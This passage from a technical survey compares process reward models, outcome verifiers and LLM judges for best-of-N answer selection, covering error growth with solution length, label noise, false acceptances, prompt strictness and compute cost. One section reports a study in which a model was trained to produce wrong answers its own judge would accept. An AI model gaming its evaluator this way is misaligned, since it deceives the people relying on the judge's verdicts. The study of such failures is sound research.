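A short wrong solution can then have a better chance of passing than a long correct one. If the evaluator misses the only mistake in a ten-step solution half the time, that solution passes with probability 0.5 × 0.98⁹, or 42%. Assuming independent errors is pessimistic, because an evaluator's errors often cluster in solutions that are hard for it to evaluate. More of the long correct solutions would therefore pass than this calculation suggests.

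Lee and colleagues turn the idea into a theorem. Let f be the true probability that a solution is correct and f̂ the evaluator's score. They measure the error as log f̂ − log f, which is 0 for a perfect score and 0.69 for one that is twice as high as it should be. They assume that the last step is correct only if all the earlier ones are, so that

f = u₁ × u₂ × … × u_T

where u_t is the probability that step t is correct given that all earlier steps are. The PRM estimates each u_t and multiplies the estimates, so its log-error is the sum of its log-errors on the T steps. The theorem makes three assumptions about the random part of these step errors:

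- Their average variance is at least σ².
- Errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and closer ones have a covariance of at least −ρ, which limits how much they can cancel out.
- σ² is greater than 2kρ.

The expected squared log-error of the PRM is then at least

(σ² − 2kρ) × T

The proof adds up variances. Each of the T steps contributes at least σ², and at most kT pairs of nearby steps can each reduce the total by up to 2ρ. With σ² = 0.04, k = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.2 for ten steps and 1.0 for fifty.

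For the generative process verifier, σ² becomes σ² + τ², where τ² is the extra variance from sampling a written check. Averaging many checks doesn't remove the growth with length, under a further assumption about how the variance behaves. For the ORM and the generative outcome verifier, the theorem gives an upper limit instead:

expected squared log-error ≤ v + b

Here v is an upper bound on the variance of the random error, and b is the average squared bias. T is absent from the formula mostly because Lee and colleagues assume that v doesn't depend on length. Under the theorem, b can still grow as solutions get longer. The contrast between scoring steps and scoring whole solutions is therefore partly assumed.

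The theorem also differs from the main experiments by multiplying the PRM's step scores instead of taking their minimum. Suppose every step is correct and the PRM's scores are independent and spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. For T steps, the expected product is 0.9^T, which is 0.35 for ten steps and 0.005 for fifty. The expected minimum is 0.8 + 0.2/(T + 1), which is 0.818 for ten steps and 0.804 for fifty. The minimum also falls with length, because more steps give more chances of a low score, but in this example it falls far less than the product.

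Like ThinkPRM, the generative process verifier gives one score after the whole check, so it doesn't multiply step scores in the experiments either. *StrictPRMBench* (2026), an audit of rules for combining step scores, describes the bias against long sequences from multiplying scores as already established for other methods that score sequences.

Taking the minimum selected about as well as taking the product, which suggests that multiplying errors was not the main problem. A large log-error doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice, because an error that lowers every candidate's score by the same factor leaves their order unchanged.

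The direct evidence on length is mixed. Lee and colleagues sorted the MMLU-Pro solutions into eight groups by number of steps, with one or two in the shortest group and 14 to 162 in the longest, and measured how well each evaluator told correct answers from incorrect ones. As solutions got longer, the PRM and the generative process verifier got considerably worse relative to the two evaluators that score whole solutions, which supports the idea that long solutions are harder for step scorers.

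For selection, they correlated the average number of steps in each subject with each evaluator's gain over the majority vote:

| Evaluator | Correlation across 14 subjects |
|---|---|
| ORM | 0.316 |
| PRM | −0.058 |
| Generative outcome verifier | 0.399 |
| Generative process verifier | −0.608 |

With only 14 subjects, a correlation weaker than about 0.53 isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the generative process verifier's correlation is strong enough. The scalar PRM's correlation is close to zero, so there is no sign here that longer solutions reduced its gain over the vote.

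### Solutions that recover from a mistake

A solution can also contain a real mistake and correct it later. Suppose a generator starts the jacket problem like solution C, then notices its error:

| Step | Text | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of €80 is €20, so the raised price is €100. | 0.96 |
| 2 | The cut is 25% as well, so it is €20 again. | 0.12 |
| 3 | No, the cut is 25% of €100, which is €25. | 0.93 |
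| 4 | €100 − €25 = €75. | 0.95 |

The answer is right, but the minimum is 0.12, barely above the 0.10 for solution C, which never corrects the mistake. A generative process verifier that stops at the first wrong step would not reach the correction. The theorem does not cover solutions that correct a mistake, because it assumes that a correct last step implies correct earlier steps.

Lee and colleagues found that 521 of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench (15.3%) have a wrong step but a correct final answer. These make up 31% of the solutions with a correct answer. The PRM and the generative process verifier did particularly badly on them. Increasing model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved both outcome evaluators but made both step scorers worse, perhaps because the larger models had learned more thoroughly that one wrong step makes a solution wrong.

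Lee and colleagues call these solutions "aha" cases, but many probably don't include a recovery from an error. The experts who labelled them for Zheng and colleagues marked only the first error and counted missing justifications as errors. A solution could therefore be in this group because it skipped part of a proof, or because two mistakes cancelled out. A step scorer that rejects such a solution may be scoring its steps correctly.

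The test also favours lenient evaluators, because every solution in the group has a correct final answer and an evaluator that accepted everything would get a perfect score. To check whether the ORM and the generative outcome verifier used the reasoning, Lee and colleagues replaced every step before the last with steps from other solutions. Both evaluators then did much worse, and the larger versions declined more, so both were evidently doing more than recognising a familiar answer.

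But this doesn't show that they recognised when a solution had recovered from a mistake. In the maths experiments, the ORM had also learned to reject any solution with a wrong step, so it may have accepted these solutions because it missed their mistakes.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, provide a cleaner test. They collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set had no wrong steps, and in the other the generator made a mistake and then corrected it. The table shows how often three PRMs accepted the solutions:

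| PRM | No wrong steps | Mistake corrected later |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

All three penalized recovery, but the strongest lost only 10 points. The weakness therefore depends a great deal on the particular PRM.

The result also depends on how the steps are labelled. Yang and colleagues had a language model label every step, including those after the first mistake. A step that built on a mistake counted as wrong, while one that corrected it or began a sound new approach counted as right. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million labelled examples and scored each solution by its last step, so an early mistake no longer determined the solution's score. In best-of-64 on MATH-500, the PRM reached 81.6%, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it only tied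 for first place.

In a closer comparison, they labelled the same solutions, almost a million steps in total, once by their own rules and once by rollouts. With a Qwen generator, the PRM trained on labels from their rules scored 78.6% in best-of-64, and the one trained on rollout labels scored 76.0%. With a Llama generator, the scores were 51.8% and 43.6%. The labelling method changed along with the rules, so some of the gain may have come from more accurate labels.

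These results suggest that PRMs don't have to reject solutions that correct their own mistakes. But the older assumption that a solution is correct only if every step is correct remains common. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a PRM on this principle. Its main analysis leaves out solutions that correct themselves, though the paper says the method can be adapted to them.

### Noisy step labels

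The evaluators were trained on step labels from humans in maths and from a language model on MMLU-Pro. Outcome labels for multiple-choice questions come from the answer key, so they don't have the noise of the language model's step labels. On MMLU-Pro, the four evaluators therefore had the same base model and solutions, but their labels differed in quality.

To test how much noise matters, Lee and colleagues corrupted the human-labelled maths data, trained verifiers on it, and tested them on GSM8K. They varied the share of solutions affected and the probability of flipping each step label in those solutions. The scalar PRM was very sensitive to the noise, while the generative process verifier was much less so, even with only one check per solution.

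One reason for the PRM's sensitivity may be that its training stops at the first step labelled wrong. If a labeller mistakenly marks step 2 of a ten-step solution as wrong, the PRM learns that a sound step is wrong and never trains on the remaining eight steps.

Random flips only roughly imitate a language model's mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B was told to mark hard-to-verify steps as bad, so its labels probably err consistently in one direction. A PRM can learn such a bias as if it were part of the task.

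Rollout labels are also noisy, and the noise seems to get worse with length. When Yang and colleagues had two different completers label the same 1,000 solutions, the completers agreed on only 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions. Rollouts can also label a wrong step as right because later reasoning corrects it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to read the rest of the solution and relabel such steps as incorrect.

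Lee and colleagues also tried to improve the labels by having Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the MMLU-Pro steps, but they replaced only 60% of the labels because of a problem reading its output. Best-of-16 accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions rose from 65.6% to 66.6% for the PRM and from 64.3% to 64.8% for the generative process verifier. Either the new labels were not much better, or label noise explains only a small part of the 5.8-point gap between the generative process verifier and the generative outcome verifier in this test.

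### How filtering removes long solutions

The generative process verifier had been robust to noise in maths, so Lee and colleagues looked for another cause of its poor results on MMLU-Pro. They found that one cause was the filter on its training checks, which keeps a check only if the verdict on every step matches that step's label.

A long solution gives the checker more chances to disagree with a label. Suppose the checker agrees with each step's label 95% of the time, independently across steps. Its check of a correct three-step solution then passes the filter 86% of the time (0.95³), and its check of a correct thirty-step solution passes 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). The verifier therefore trains mostly on short solutions but has to judge long ones at test time.

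Lee and colleagues measured this shift with the Wasserstein distance. Here it is roughly the average number of steps by which solution lengths in the training set would have to change to match those in the test set. Before filtering, the distance on MMLU-Pro was 0.20. The table shows what happened after filtering:

| Subject | Checks kept, outcome verifier | Checks kept, process verifier | Distance, outcome verifier | Distance, process verifier |
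|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 51.1% | 28.0% | 0.53 | 3.08 |
| Psychology | 28.3% | 22.8% | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Law | 51.6% | 22.7% | 0.09 | 1.28 |
| Maths | 70.3% | 30.8% | 0.28 | 4.66 |
| Physics | 77.0% | 34.2% | 1.20 | 5.95 |
| Engineering | 37.0% | 13.5% | 3.61 | 12.74 |

The shift is much larger for the process verifier, and it is also large for the maths questions in MMLU-Pro. In the separate maths experiment with human labels, filtering had the opposite effect. The unfiltered solutions were 2.76 away from the test set, the outcome verifier's training set was 2.43 away, and the process verifier's was only 1.60 away. The problem therefore depends on the labels, the filter and the test set together, rather than on step checking working only in maths.

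Across the 14 subjects, the process verifier's gain over the majority vote tended to be smaller where the distance was larger, with a correlation of −0.625. The other three evaluators showed no such relation. The subjects with the largest distances, such as engineering and physics, may also have the longest solutions, so this correlation and the earlier one with length could largely reflect the same effect. Neither correlation proves that the missing training examples caused the errors.

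Lee and colleagues also tried a looser filter, which offers a more direct test. They kept a check of a correct solution if it approved every step, and a check of an incorrect solution if it found any error, even if that error was not the labelled one. This kept 45.5% of the checks instead of 28.0% and reduced the distance from 3.08 to 2.00. Best-of-16 accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, about a tenth of the generative outcome verifier's lead.

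If the shift were the main cause, removing a third of it would probably have helped more. Another possible cause is that the process verifier stops at the first step it rejects, so one mistaken rejection decides the verdict. An outcome verifier can continue past that step and correct the mistake. Lee and colleagues did not train a process verifier that continues after rejecting a step, so their experiments can't separate the two explanations.

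### Weighing the study against ThinkPRM

ThinkPRM, the generative process verifier of Khalifa and colleagues, had looked much better than a scalar PRM. The apparent conflict arises partly because they did not compare ThinkPRM with a trained generative outcome verifier. The generative process verifier also beat the scalar PRM in Lee and colleagues' maths experiment.

ThinkPRM learned from human labels on maths solutions, which averaged 9.5 steps and went up to 53, and then judged physics and code without further training. Lee and colleagues' verifier instead learned from a language model's labels in all 14 subjects. Neither study trained a generative process verifier on human step labels outside maths, so it remains unclear whether the method or the labels limited such verifiers' performance there.

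Lee and colleagues provide stronger evidence than ThinkPRM on selecting finished responses across subjects. Their main test has 2,063 questions and five generators, and they average results over five training runs. ThinkPRM's results outside maths come from fewer than 300 problems. But its physics and code results show that a verifier trained on a few good step labels can transfer to other subjects.

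The studies also differ on filtering. Khalifa and colleagues used human labels and got a better verifier from a strict filter than from a looser one, while Lee and colleagues used automatic labels and found almost no difference between a strict and a looser filter. A strict filter discards more data, so it is probably worth using only when the step labels are good.

A solution's length alone doesn't rule out judging it step by step. Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM's lead over the scalar PRM came mainly from harder problems, and harder problems in ProcessBench tend to have longer solutions.

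Lee and colleagues name three limits of their study. They trained all the evaluators by supervised fine-tuning, they trained only LoRA adapters (small sets of weights added to an unchanged model), and none of the evaluators could use tools. The adapters are unlikely to explain the difference from ThinkPRM, because Khalifa and colleagues also trained adapters for their 14-billion-parameter version. Tools might help in some subjects, but running code added less than two points to GenPRM's F1 in maths.

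The restriction to supervised fine-tuning matters more, because a matched comparison that included reinforcement learning could rank the two generative verifiers differently. The kind of reinforcement learning Fan and colleagues used needs neither step labels nor a filter that discards long solutions, so it avoids two of the problems Lee and colleagues identified.

Lee and colleagues' best-of-N experiments also cover only finished responses. ThinkPRM's clearest success was in step-level beam search, which requires scoring unfinished responses, as the judges in JETTS did. Lee and colleagues didn't test how well their generative outcome verifier, trained only on complete solutions, would score these.

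## Why the selected response is often wrong

In best-of-N, a response can win because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. Sampling more candidates makes both more likely. On a problem that the generator rarely solves, almost every candidate is wrong, so the winner is more likely to be an overrated wrong response than a correct one.

### How false acceptances limit best-of-N

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, and a program picks at random among those it accepts. If 20% of the generator's responses are correct, then out of every 100 the judge accepts 18 correct ones (90% of 20) and 8 wrong ones (10% of 80), so the pick is right 18 times out of 26, or about 69% of the time. If only 2% are correct, the judge accepts 1.8 correct ones and 9.8 wrong ones per 100, and the pick is right about 16% of the time.

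The number of samples doesn't appear in this calculation. More samples make it more likely that the judge accepts something, but they add wrong acceptances as fast as correct ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let a be the probability that a sample is correct and the judge accepts it, and s the probability that the judge accepts a sample at all. With N samples, the chance of ending up with a correct response is

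(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the judge accepts at least one response, and a/s is the 69% or 16% from above. If the judge accepts nothing, the formula counts that as a failure. For the judge in the example, it gives:

| Samples | 20% correct: pick is right | 20% correct: oracle | 2% correct: pick is right | 2% correct: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
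| 10 | 66% | 89% | 11% | 18% |
| 100 | 69% | 100% | 16% | 87% |

On the harder problem, a hundred samples usually include a correct response, but the judge picks a correct one only 16% of the time. Accepting every correct response would raise this only to 17%, while halving the share of incorrect responses it accepts, from 10% to 5%, would raise it to 27%.

An accepted response is suspect if the judge rejected many others first. If a judge rejects thirty responses and accepts the next, the problem is probably hard for the generator, and on hard problems most acceptances are mistakes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a version of this. When about one response in N passes an imperfect check, the expected share of passes that are false rises with N.

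*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied the same limit with unit tests in place of a judge. Models sampled short programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and a much larger set of tests then checked whether it worked. A working program earned one point, a faulty one that had passed incurred a penalty, and finding no passing program scored zero. With a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though sampling was free. When the penalty was larger than the one-point reward, the best choice with some weak models was not to sample at all.

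### When more samples make the choice worse

With the yes/no judge, accuracy on a problem levels off but never falls as samples are added. An evaluator that scores on a finer scale can do worse, because the program selects only from the responses with the highest scores. Iyengar proves that accuracy then converges to the share of those responses that are correct, which can be higher or lower than the share among all the responses the evaluator would accept.

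Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak evaluators and found that it beat LLM judges on one benchmark but did worse than them on another. With 4 to 64 solutions per problem, choosing the top-scoring solution gave the right answer on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% when choosing by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing by the same score was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

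Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, worked out when extra samples start to do harm in a simplified model, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026. In this model, a response is a number y, and the generator draws its responses from a normal distribution. The right answer is μ_T, but the judge rewards closeness to a different number, μ_R:

reward = −(y − μ_R)²

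A program draws k responses and picks one with probability proportional to e^(reward/T). At T = 0, it always picks the response with the highest reward, which is called best-of-N.

If μ_R is close enough to μ_T, every additional sample reduces the expected error. If they are far apart, the expected error falls and then rises as the number of samples grows, so there is a finite best number.

Suppose the right answer is 10, the generator's responses average 8 with a standard deviation of 2, and the judge picks the response closest to 13. A single response has an average squared error of 8. Best-of-5 reduces this to about 2, because the selected response is on average much closer to 10. With best-of-20, the selected response is usually too high, and the error rises to about 4. With enough samples, the selected response is almost exactly 13 and the error is about 9, which is worse than using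 no judge. If the judge instead picked the response closest to 10.5, more samples would keep reducing the error.

A program can reduce this damage by following the judge less strictly. For a flawed judge, some value of T above zero can give a lower error than always taking the top response, and the best T falls as the judge improves. Halder and Pehlevan also show, without assuming a normal distribution, that a weak preference for high-reward responses lowers the error exactly when higher rewards tend to go with smaller errors. A strong preference can still raise the error if responses with unusually high or low rewards also tend to have large errors.

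They tested the predictions with Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. With Mistral-7B as a simply prompted judge, the error was lowest at a finite number of samples. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the error fell slowly and almost steadily as the number of samples grew. These results agree with the theory only qualitatively. The difference probably reflects the evaluators' quality rather than their type, since Mistral-7B is a small general-purpose model and the PRM was trained to check maths. Scalar models can also have an optimal number of samples. With Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, performance fell beyond 400 candidates.

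### Mistakes that judges share

Consulting more judges removes a mistake only if most of the judges avoid it. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight LLM judges on solutions to MATH-500 problems by Llama-3.1-70B. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the correct solutions and 51% of the wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong solutions were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

If six of the eight judges accept a wrong solution, a judge chosen at random accepts it 75% of the time. A majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, accepts it 95% of the time. If only two of the eight accept it, the same vote reduces the acceptance rate from 25% to 5%. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the highest accuracy attainable on a problem exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong responses by a larger factor than that of correct responses.

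On MATH-500, using nine calls instead of one raised acceptance of wrong solutions by about 5% and of correct ones by about 3%. Selection accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and accuracy rose by 4.8 points with 64 answers per question. A developer can check which case applies by running the judges on a small set of labelled problems.

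### Critiques that dwell on style

A judge can explain what is wrong with a response, so a generator could use the explanation to write a better one. Zhou and colleagues tested this in JETTS with the six judges that can both rate and criticize a single response. The generator wrote a greedy response and revised it up to nine times, guided by the judge's critiques. The judge then picked the best version from at most ten, the number of responses in their best-of-10 test.

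They compared refinement with greedy decoding and with best-of-10 using the same judge, and kept the lower of the two ratios, so a ratio above 1 would mean that refinement beat both. The six judges' average ratios ranged from 0.941 to 0.996, and refinement did not clearly beat both alternatives on any dataset. The largest losses, up to 10%, were on instruction following, where the same judges had been most helpful as selectors.

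The revisions rarely improved the solutions. A version picked at random was about as good as the greedy response, and the best version was worse than the best of ten independent samples. Llama-3.1-8B revised its responses far more often than the other generators, but its original response most often won the final comparison.

Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 of these refinements and found two main problems. Judges gave high scores to responses with real mistakes for qualities such as being easy to follow, so their feedback didn't prompt the generator to correct the mistakes. Judges also criticized minor points of style in correct responses, and the revisions sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. A judge that overrates clear writing will probably do the same in best-of-N, although these examples come only from refinement. Newer judges may write more useful critiques.

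### Strict and lenient instructions

Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, examined how judges choose among programs. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems, and unit tests hidden from the judges determined which worked. For each problem, Zhou selected a program at random from those the judge accepted.

Qwen3-1.7B first judged its own programs. It approved about 47% of the selected programs when each problem had one candidate, and 88% when each had 16. The share of selected programs that passed the tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%. The rise in approval is unsurprising, because a judge that accepts some programs will nearly always find one to accept among 16. The failure is that the pass rate stayed flat even though the judge could partly tell working programs from faulty ones. It accepted about 88% of the working programs and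 45% of the faulty ones. If 30% of the programs for every problem had worked, about 46% of its picks would have worked.

This is probably because most of the working programs belonged to a few easy problems, where a random pick would also have succeeded. On the other problems, nearly everything the judge accepted was wrong. Iyengar documents the same unevenness in maths. Llama-3-8B solved MATH problems in 27% of its attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

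Chenyu Zhou then had other judges evaluate the same programs under a strict and a lenient instruction. The table shows each judge's approval rate for the selected programs minus their pass rate, in percentage points, with 16 candidates per problem. A negative number means the judge approved fewer programs than passed.

| Judge | Strict instruction | Lenient instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | +52 | +64 |
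| Llama-3.1-8B | −11 | +72 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −9 | +16 |

The programs were the same in both columns, so the 83-point difference for Llama-3.1-8B came from the instruction alone. In a related test on single programs, the model rejected every faulty program when given a strict prompt, but also 90% of the working ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of the working programs and 92% of the faulty ones. A selector using the strict prompt would rarely have anything to choose from, while one using the balanced prompt would do little better than picking at random.

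Judges from different families also accepted many of the same faulty programs. Sixteen percent of the faulty programs were accepted by all three of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, 2.4 times as many as would be expected if the judges made mistakes independently.

### Solving the problem first

A judge may be harder to mislead if it writes its own solution before evaluating someone else's. Chenyu Zhou tried this on the same programs. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the approval rate and the pass rate fell from 38 to 23 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 59 to 64 points, because the model was comparing the programs with its own solutions, most of which were wrong. Qwen3-14B did no better than Qwen3-8B.

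The effect was much larger on grade school maths. There, Chenyu Zhou had trained Qwen3-4B to write answers that it would accept as a judge, which made its wrong answers unusually convincing. When the prompt told the judge to work out the problem itself before scoring, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first and accept only answers that matched, it accepted 1.2%. In both cases, the judge could see the answer it was scoring.

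Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems, so it could have rejected nearly all the wrong answers. With the first prompt, the answer the judge was shown evidently influenced its own calculation. A judge that works out its answer independently can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, which could happen at most 7% of the time here. The rule needs an answer that a program can match exactly, so it doesn't work for open-ended responses.

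### Selecting or solving

A judge that solves 93% of the problems could return its own answers. When best-of-N with a strong judge beats a majority vote, the gain may come from the judge's ability to answer the question rather than its choice among the candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates these two effects with multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each question eight times, and a second model was given frames from the video and picked one of the answers.

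The study adds two controls. In the first, a judge's pick counts as correct only if it is among the generator's answers, because a judge can name an option that the generator never gave. A weak judge did this on up to 13% of questions. In the second, the same judge answers the question without seeing the candidates. The selection increment is the judge's accuracy with the candidates minus its accuracy without them.

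On 1,837 questions from Video-Holmes, a single answer from the generator was right 55.6% of the time, the majority vote 58.9% and the oracle 78.8%.

| Judge | Answering alone | Choosing among eight answers | Selection increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5 | 51.8 | +19.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7 | 57.3 | +17.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7 | 58.6 | +10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1 | 62.0 | +7.9 |
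| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4 | 61.9 | +2.5 |

The weakest judge gained the most from seeing the candidates, mainly because it did so badly alone, but it still finished 7 points below the vote. Only the two strongest judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark, beat the vote, and Muse Spark gained little over answering alone. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest lead over the vote, at 3.1 points, but under the stricter scoring this lead was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

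The increment can be misleading even as a measure of what the candidates add. Qwen3.5-27B, which generated the candidates, had the largest increment as a judge, 28.7 points, because it scored only 27.7% when answering directly. The candidates were its own reasoned attempts, which were right twice as often.

On TempCompass, another set of video questions, selection by Muse Spark beat the vote by 7.9 points. But Muse Spark was about a point more accurate when it answered the questions itself, so sampling eight answers from another model wasted computation. On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, both frontier judges did worse than the vote. These checks need only the vote and one extra call per question, so a developer can run them on a labelled sample before adopting best-of-N.

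### Hard problems and strong generators

Judges often solve the problem even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, so their mistakes depend on how hard the problem is. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this with 15 language models, each serving as both generator and judge. They used 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge problems and 901 problems that required reasoning about a text or a scientific question. The judges wrote out their reasoning and judged each response correct or incorrect without seeing a reference answer. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

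Judges accepted more of the correct responses on easier problems, but they didn't consistently reject more of the wrong ones. Their written evaluations suggest that this is because judges tended to work out their own answer and compare the response with it. On hard problems their own answer was often wrong, which led them to reject correct responses. This mistake appeared in 39% of the evaluations that rejected a correct response to a hard problem. Best-of-N therefore loses correct responses on hard problems, where few of the sampled responses are correct.

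Stronger generators mainly made wrong responses harder for judges to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak generators more often make errors that are easy to spot, such as contradictions and arithmetic slips. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those. If it rejects 68% of the wrong ones, a random pick among the accepted solutions is right 74% of the time. If it rejects only 17%, the pick is right 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% without a judge. Rejecting wrong solutions is also how a judge can help a weaker generator nearly match a stronger one. On a group of fairly easy maths problems, Gemma-2-9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma-2-27B, but only 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o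 filtered both models' solutions.

Iyengar measured how often faulty programs pass unit tests, and the rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass such tests are more often faulty when they come from a weaker model. Both findings can be true, because the share of faulty programs among those that pass also depends on how many working programs the model writes. Suppose the tests pass every working program, and that the weaker model is right 10% of the time and the stronger one 90%. At Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weaker model's passing programs are then faulty, compared with 3% of the stronger model's.

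A stronger judge helps most on problems of medium difficulty. *Variation in Verification* found that judging accuracy on these problems rose almost linearly with the judge's own ability to solve problems. On hard maths problems, accuracy soon levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When problems were very hard or very easy, or solutions came from strong generators, GPT-4o was little more useful as a filter than Qwen2.5-7B, and neither added much. Newer judges can solve more problems, so the point where improvement stops has probably moved since 2025.

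A judge is also more likely to choose wrongly when the candidates are close in quality. Landesberg found that when GPT-5 compared pairs of chatbot responses it had rated equal, it was right 66% of the time if their reference scores were close and 94% if they were far apart. Many of its mistakes therefore lowered the quality of the selected response only slightly. In maths or code, however, a small slip can make an otherwise correct response wrong.

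### Which faults reward models share

False acceptances also limit scalar reward models, because the calculation uses only how often an evaluator accepts correct and wrong responses. A reward model can be treated as accepting any response that scores above some cut-off. This limit is consistent with *Large Language Monkeys*, which reports that reward-model selection plateaus. Montgomery and colleagues found that reward models can even do worse than the majority vote.

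Reward models seem less vulnerable to strong generators. Iyengar tested 19 of them on MATH-500 solutions by two versions of Llama 3.1. With a fixed cut-off, 16 accepted more wrong solutions from the 70-billion-parameter version than from the 8-billion-parameter one. But when Iyengar adjusted the cut-off so that 90% of each generator's correct solutions passed, only 9 accepted more wrong solutions from the larger version, which is what chance would give. The reward models had given higher scores to both correct and wrong solutions from the stronger generator, which makes no difference when best-of-N ranks responses from a single generator.

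The loss looks more serious for judges. *Variation in Verification* found that as generators got stronger, judges rejected a much smaller share of wrong responses and accepted only a slightly larger share of correct ones. The study used plain verdicts, so a stricter cut-off on the probability of "Correct" might recover part of the loss. It also didn't include scalar models, so its findings on problem difficulty apply only to judges.

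Scalar models don't write critiques or take instructions, so the results on those don't apply to them, but they may still favour style over correctness if their training data did. They also can't answer a question without being given candidate responses, so the selection increment can't be used to measure how much of their success depends on an ability to solve the problem.

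## What each evaluator costs and what the compute buys

Judging a set of responses can take more computation than generating them. A user could instead use the same computation to sample more responses and take a majority vote, so a judge is worth using only if it beats that alternative. When compute is limited, it usually doesn't, and a small scalar model that adjusts the vote is the better choice. Judges do better when there is so much compute that extra samples no longer improve the vote.

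### Reading and writing

Researchers measure computation in FLOPs, the individual arithmetic operations a model performs. Fadeeva and colleagues use the common estimate that a model with P parameters needs about 2 × P × T FLOPs to process T tokens, whether it reads or writes them.

An LLM judge takes much longer than a scalar model to evaluate a response. A scalar model receives the whole response at once, so a GPU can process all the tokens in parallel and produce the score in one forward pass. A judge processes the response in the same way but then generates its evaluation one token at a time. Each new token takes another pass, so an evaluation of 3,000 tokens takes about 3,000 passes in a row.

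Sampling N responses and having a judge evaluate each one M times takes N generations and N × M evaluations. When both models are the same size and an evaluation is about as long as a response, this takes as much compute as generating N × (1 + M) responses. For example, sampling 32 responses and evaluating each twice takes as much compute as sampling 96. These counts are for pointwise judging; a pairwise round-robin takes more calls, and listwise selection takes fewer.

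Lee and colleagues measured how long evaluators built on the same base model took per response on MMLU-Pro, so the differences come from generating text, not from model size. The ORM and the PRM each took 0.0005 seconds. The generative outcome verifier took 0.0571 seconds for its ten checks, so a single check took about 11 times as long as a scalar score. The generative process verifier took less time, 0.0306 seconds, because it stops at the first step it rejects. Lee and colleagues recommend scalar models when compute or response time is limited, and the generative outcome verifier when reliability matters more, especially in medicine and law.

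Scalar models use little compute only if they are small. Fadeeva and colleagues paired a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter PRM, so by the estimate above, scoring a token took nearly five times as much compute as generating it. They also tested scorers with 19 million parameters, which add almost no compute.

*HSRM* (2026) describes an even smaller scorer, which uses the vectors that the generator has already computed instead of processing the text again. The scorer has about 3,500 times fewer parameters than a 7-billion-parameter PRM and uses roughly 100,000 times fewer FLOPs per response. On GSM8K, an easy test, it matched that PRM when choosing among responses from the larger generators. It needs the generator's internal vectors, which users of commercial services can rarely access.

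### Judging 32 solutions to a competition problem

Montgomery and colleagues compared the compute used by a scalar model and a judge on AIME 2025, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The scalar model was the 1.5-billion-parameter ORM that had lost to the majority vote. The judge was the 32-billion-parameter Heimdall. Shi and Jin trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one (*Heimdall*, 2025). They left out problems that the generator always or never solved, because a judge could get those verdicts right by recognising easy and hard problems instead of checking the solutions. Training raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 solutions from 62.5% to 94.5%.

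The table shows the average cost per problem. The times are for one H100 GPU.

| Operation | FLOPs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring them with the ORM | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 seconds |
| Judging each once with Heimdall | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Judging each twice with Heimdall | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

The ORM adds 2% to the FLOPs of sampling and 0.1% to the time. One round of Heimdall's evaluations takes 1.5 times as many FLOPs as sampling the solutions, and about 76 times as many as the ORM.

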